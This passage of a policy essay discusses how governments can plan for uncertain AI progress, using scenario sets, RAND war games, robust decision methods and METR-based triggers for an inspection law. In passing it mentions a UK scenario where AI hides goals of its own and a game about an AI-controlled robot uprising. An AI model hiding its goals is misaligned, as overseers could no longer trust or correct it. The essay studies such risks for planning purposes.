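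The war-game comparison is a good argument for writing scenarios, but a weaker one for relying on a single scenario. Armies can replay a game from different starting positions, against opponents who make their own choices. AI 2027 has one starting position and two endings, both with a fast takeoff. An official who tested a plan against it would learn nothing about how the plan would do if progress stalled. The AI 2027 team agrees that several scenarios are better than one, and held a contest to encourage others. The team recommends titotal's entry, *Slopworld*, to readers who want a different view, although titotal doesn't present it as a forecast.

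### Official scenarios for advanced AI

Governments and international bodies have begun to publish sets of scenarios that include both fast and slow AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible and give no probabilities.

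The British set has five futures, each scored from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. Two of the scores are enough to show a gap.

| Future in 2030 | AI capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 |

In Take-Off, automated AI research leads to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and hides goals of its own. None of the futures combines very capable AI with slow adoption, the case that was easy to overlook in the retraining example. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI leads to wider use, but acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. It also leaves out a complete stall, since even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than in 2026.

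The slow scenarios quickly became outdated. In the stalled scenario from Hobbs and colleagues, which used evidence up to October 2025, AI can do tasks that take people hours. METR's latest time horizon, 27 hours, is already longer. In Britain's two slow scenarios, the AI of 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't make breakthroughs on its own. This limit is hard to reconcile with the proof about fluid flow that OpenAI's AI produced in September 2026, three months after the scenarios were published. AI progress could still stall, so planners should keep a slow scenario but start it from what AI can do now.

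Britain's health department went further and dropped all the scenarios in which AI progresses slowly. It took advanced AI as given, reasoning that what matters for health care is how the country uses it. It tested its policies only in the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This simplifies the exercise, but it can't show what would happen to a hospital plan that relied on savings from AI if the technology disappointed. Bonneville's electricity plans had a similar gap.

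The resemblance between the OECD and British scenario sets is only weak evidence that either is right, because the two are not fully independent. The OECD paper's lead author, Hamish Hobbs, is among the outside experts the British team thanks for advice or review, and both teams drew on METR's time horizons.

Without probabilities, planners also can't use scenarios to decide how much to spend. Scenarios can help them estimate the loss that a measure would avoid in a fast takeoff, but not how likely a fast takeoff is. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners stop debating exact probabilities and prepare for futures that are plausible, important and difficult, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. That is reasonable for cheap preparations such as writing an emergency plan, but the government still needs a rough probability of a fast takeoff to decide on a $20 billion programme.

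### Tabletop exercises and real decisions

Tabletop exercises, unlike written scenarios, require participants to make decisions under pressure. In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, participants play senior US officials facing a crisis. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios by late 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

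*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of one game. Participants first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company believed it had already built AGI and wanted government support. Their advice to the president depended on how much time they thought they had and whether they expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage. Participants brought both of these assumptions about takeoff to the game without a model. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The game revealed the disagreement but couldn't show who was right.

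Other games have produced lists of things governments should have ready. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that participants in four sessions about an uprising by AI-controlled robots wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis began. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) propose better disease surveillance and early warning, among other measures, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. Games like these can reveal that nobody has the authority or information to act, but a scenario that assumes dangerous AI already exists does not test a plan for slow AI progress.

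It's hard to find a decision about AI that changed because of scenario planning. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies, but its detailed example, from the health department, explains how officials adapted the scenarios, not what they then did differently. The OECD's paper contributed to another report, the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The RAND reports record what participants recommended in a game.

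Business has at least one clearer case. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario about a deregulated global market with convincing UPS managers to invest in retail locations. The article treats this as an anecdote, since UPS might have invested anyway. Governments could collect better evidence by asking officials before and after an exercise what they would decide, then checking a year later what they did.

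## Plans that still work when the model is wrong

Scenarios can show where a plan would fail, but planners still have to decide what to change. Methods for making that decision already exist, because people planning armies, climate policy and flood defences have long had to act on forecasts that might be wrong.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning around 1990, while they were helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends to predict the future, which stopped working when the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommend starting from an existing plan and asking what has to be true for it to work. The method has five steps:

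1. List the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that the plan depends on and that could fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show that an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on dry weather, so that morning's forecast is a signpost. If the car is unreliable, repairing it is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedge.

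Suppose a government agency plans to test every leading AI model in the two weeks before its public release.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models do no serious harm before release | An unreleased model causes an incident | Get a legal right to test models before companies use them internally | Train a team that can start work inside a company at short notice |
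| Companies will share what testers need | A company withholds important evidence | Make access a condition of government contracts | Set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers |
| Two weeks is long enough | Testers can't finish their most important tests | Negotiate longer access | Develop short tests that predict the results of long ones |

The signposts for the first two assumptions have already appeared in the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, so the agency should be changing its plan now.

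Unnoticed assumptions are especially dangerous. In late 2000, Dewar told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to rely on the economic boom continuing. The remark surprised the planner, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. This is only an anecdote, and Dewar and colleagues accept that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works.

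### Robust decision-making

A plan can also fail because of an unlucky combination of assumptions, and takeoff models have dozens of uncertain settings. Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to search for the combinations that make a plan fail. Analysts run several possible plans through hundreds or thousands of futures, varying the settings and preferably the model. They look for what each plan's failures have in common, change the plan to fix that weakness, and run it again. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* reports that researchers have used the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

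Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan available for that future. Suppose the testing agency can choose a crash programme, a steady six-year programme, or a small core team with contracts that let it expand quickly. The table shows each plan's value after costs, in invented units, depending on when AI automates AI research.

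| Plan | 2028 | 2032 | Not before 2040 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 50 | 30 | −20 | 20 |
| Steady programme | 5 | 40 | 0 | 45 |
| Core team that can expand | 35 | 36 | −3 | 15 |

The core team is at most 15 units behind the best plan in each of these futures, though it is never the best itself. The agency can choose it without a precise forecast. If the two later dates are equally likely, the core team has the highest expected value whenever the chance of 2028 is between about 10% and 43%.

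In a real analysis, each column would contain many simulated futures. The analysts might find that the core team nearly always does badly when AI arrives before 2029 and expansion takes more than nine months. The agency could then fix that weakness, for example by completing security checks on extra staff in advance. The method can't reveal a danger that none of the models include, and its results depend on which futures the analysts consider. If they had left out 2028, the steady programme would have had no regret.

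### Whether a robust plan exists

Titotal, who audited the AI 2027 timelines model, recommends making plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. A reasonable objection is that such plans may not exist, or may not work well in any future. In the November 2026 post *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi says a good plan can't rely on having more time than a takeoff in 2027 would allow, and also needs a fallback in case there is no takeoff that year. Thezvi hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

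The best ways to prepare for early and late AGI can also conflict. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to influence the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend the first ten becoming an expert. A compromise between the two could achieve little in either case.

The same thing could happen to the testing agency. Suppose the core team expanded so slowly that its value was only 20 if AI automated research in 2028 and 15 if that happened in 2032. The core team would then never have the highest expected value. The agency would have to rely on a forecast, choosing the crash programme if the chance of automation in 2028 was above 25% and the steady programme if it was below.

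Whether a robust plan exists depends on the decision. Large organisations have an advantage because they can divide the work between scenarios. A ministry with 100 policy staff could have 60 prepare for a fast takeoff and 40 for a slow one, even if no single person could do both jobs well. But it can't divide an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to sign a treaty that halts frontier training.

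### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

When no single plan suits every future, planners can decide the first steps now and the rest later. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who worked on Dutch water management, developed a method for this called adaptive pathways. For each action, planners work out how much conditions can change before it stops working, and what could replace it then. They map the possible sequences of actions and choose first steps that keep good options open. They also decide what to monitor and how early they need to decide on each switch.

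The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers tidal flooding in London and along the estuary, is a working example. The Environment Agency and its partners first published it in 2012. It was the first British strategy to recommend ways of managing tidal floods for a range of possible climates (Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021). The plan protects 1.42 million people, and a 2021 review found that sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated in recent decades (Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*).

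The agency hasn't yet decided how to improve or replace the Thames Barrier, the main flood gate. It originally favoured either upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. A later review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were closer than it had thought, so the agency has kept them all open. But it has brought the deadline for choosing forward from 2050 to 2040, because the new defences have to be working by 2070. It also now wants to upgrade the defences upstream of the Barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than first planned.

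The revised plan also allows 10 to 15 years, instead of 5, for planning higher defences downstream of the Barrier, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The deadline for raising the defences is still 2040, so planning should start between 2025 and 2030, not in 2035. Even with a perfect forecast of AI progress, a government could start too late if it underestimated how long its own response would take.

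The agency reviews its monitoring data about every five years, most recently in 2026 (Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2023)). This interval is a sixth of the 30 years it allows from choosing the Barrier's successor to having it in operation. At the same ratio, a government that would need 18 months to prepare an AI law should review the evidence every three months.

### Different evidence for different policies

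Sarma and colleagues at RAND divide AI policies into those that are useful on any timeline and those that make sense only on a particular one. Governments will benefit from technical staff, the ability to test AI, ways to track its progress and forums for international coordination whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if AI will advance soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it won't. A government that adopts a policy that depends on a timeline should record which timeline that is and when officials will check it again.

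A policy that works whenever takeoff begins might still fail if takeoff is fast. A testing agency is useful whether AI automates research in 2028 or 2040, but not if each test takes three months and companies build a better model every month. Officials should check each policy against different takeoff speeds as well as different arrival dates.

Different policies also need to respond to different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety rules mainly on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Testers therefore need access to models before release. Officials should also consider practical obstacles, which may keep a new ability from helping attackers much in the real world.

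Sarma and colleagues recommend steady research funding regardless of forecasts. Researchers take years to train and computing centres take years to build, so stopping and starting is wasteful. This is a good argument for funding research on measuring and controlling AI, but a weaker one for funding research that makes AI more capable, because that spending could itself bring takeoff closer or make it faster.

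Labour policy can respond to job losses, wages and productivity. If a ministry had used METR's time horizons instead, it might have greatly expanded retraining in 2026, although AI hadn't yet had a large effect on employment. But if it did nothing until jobs were lost, it would act too late, because new benefit systems and training programmes take years to legislate and set up. A ministry could build them now and expand them when it sees job losses.

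### When to start preparing

A trigger is an event that planners agree in advance will lead them to review or change a plan. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If the response takes a long time to prepare, the government needs an earlier trigger to start preparing.

Suppose a government wants inspectors working inside AI companies by the time AI reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, or about a working month, at 50% success. On the November 2026 figures from Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a 27-hour horizon that doubles about every 3.6 months, the time left is

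3.6 × log₂(160/27) = 9.2 months

so AI would reach 160 hours in about August 2027. If the government needs 18 months to pass the law and hire the inspectors, horizons will double five times while it prepares. It should have started at 160/2⁵, or 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), so AI passed that point around the end of 2025. If the government had started when METR published the 27-hour figure, AI would have a horizon of about 860 hours, or five working months, when the inspectors arrived.

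Progress could slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. If horizons returned to METR's older doubling time of seven months, AI would take 18 months to reach 160 hours. The government should then start at 27 hours, a level METR's latest figures have already reached.

The two doubling times put the 160-hour mark almost nine months apart, but under either one the government has to start now, because it is already late at the faster pace and has no time to spare at the slower one. It could wait only if progress slowed much more. With a 12-month doubling time, for example, it would have about 13 months before it had to start.

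For a response that takes L months to prepare, with a doubling time of D months, the horizon at which to start is 160/2^(L/D).

| Preparation time | Start at, if horizons double every 3.6 months | Start at, if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 18 months | 5 hours | 27 hours |
| 36 months | 9 minutes | 4.5 hours |

A government that cut its preparation time from 18 months to six could wait until AI reached 50 hours, even at the faster pace. It could save that time by passing the law and recruiting the inspectors early, so that only the start date for inspections depends on the trigger.

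The choice of indicator also affects when a trigger goes off. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on fewer than half of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks. A five-hour trigger based on those tasks would not have gone off by then, although METR's benchmark had reached five hours about ten months earlier. Naam thinks forecasters should rely on real-world data like OpenAI's, but such data come from the companies the law would regulate. A law should therefore name the test, the success rate and the organisation that runs the test. Because estimates of long horizons have wide ranges, it should also specify whether the central estimate has to reach 160 hours.

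### Triggers that people ignore or dispute

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. They would use indicators to guide regular assessments without committing governments to a response in advance. But because no government had tied a response to those achievements, the lack of policy change is only weak evidence about what a binding trigger would do, though it is good evidence that impressive results don't change policy on their own.

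Governments can act faster when they have prepared a response. Around the beginning of December 2026, US security agencies and the largest technology companies called for a rapid switch to new encryption after advances in code-breaking (thezvi, in *AI #197*). A replacement was available because the US standards agency had spent years choosing new methods and had published the first standards in 2024. Those standards were a hedge, in Dewar's sense, against the failure of existing encryption.

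Disputes over whether a trigger has been met may be harder to resolve. Dewar and colleagues say that a good signpost has to be unambiguous and can't be the result of deception. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after METR's November report that the company appeared to have already crossed it. But METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't settle the matter either, because it wasn't meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds (METR 2026). Anthropic wrote the threshold and controls most of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily show whether the company has crossed it.

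Companies could also manipulate a trigger without falsifying data, by counting more of the tasks that AI is bad at. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The average is 52% if a measure counts the two kinds equally, and 68% if monitoring makes up 80% of the tasks. A company that wanted to stay below a 60% trigger could therefore choose the equal weighting.

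Using several indicators would make this harder. Suppose each of three indicators gives a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real change 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and the trigger requires any two of them, false alarms fall to about 3% and misses to about 22%. The improvement would be smaller if one company supplied the data for all three. The law could also treat the trigger as met when a company refuses to give the data to an independent tester, so that companies gain nothing by withholding it.

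OpenAI itself thinks the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. For now, outsiders need the companies' permission for access, though access is improving. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees', according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Legal requirements for independent audits are developing slowly.

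### Triggers, reviews, expiry dates and emergency powers

Governments have other ways to change course besides binding triggers. An important difference between them is what happens if politicians can't agree.

| Method | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding trigger | The new rule takes effect | The threshold may be wrong, or companies may manipulate it |
| Scheduled review | The old rule stays | Progress may be too fast between reviews |
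| Expiry date | The rule ends | Opponents of the rule only have to delay a vote |
| Emergency power | Nothing changes | Officials may hesitate, or use the power too often |

American unemployment insurance has used binding triggers since the 1970s. One of them extends payments when a state's insured unemployment rate is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in many states stayed high but stopped rising, so those states risked losing the extra payments while people still needed them. Congress had to correct the trigger by letting states compare the rate with the previous three years instead.

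Scheduled reviews allow such corrections, but they have to be frequent. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow tenfold between annual reviews and about 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. Fixed procedures can slow even urgent decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of Pfizer's Covid vaccine. A key meeting of the US regulator's advisers took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

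An expiry date makes politicians reconsider a rule, but its effect depends on what expires. If a limit on automated AI research ends after two years, companies that dislike it benefit when politicians delay renewing it. If companies instead need a six-month permit for that research, they have to show every six months that their safeguards still work. Permits would be a heavy burden if AI progress stalled, so they suit a few leading companies better than a whole industry.

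Standing emergency powers are the fastest option and can cover dangers that nobody thought to include in a trigger, but it is hard to make sure they end. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Officials may also have too little time to use such powers well. MacAskill calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days if events had moved ten times faster.

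A legislature could combine all four in the inspection law. It could pass the law and pay for recruitment now, and have inspections start automatically when an independent tester measures a 160-hour horizon. Officials would review the threshold every three months, and the law would expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it. A minister could order inspections early, but only for 30 days without a vote. If AI progress stalled at 100 hours, the government could move the inspectors to other testing work. At METR's latest pace, AI would reach 160 hours before the government had finished recruiting, but the law would already be in force and the first inspectors could start work.
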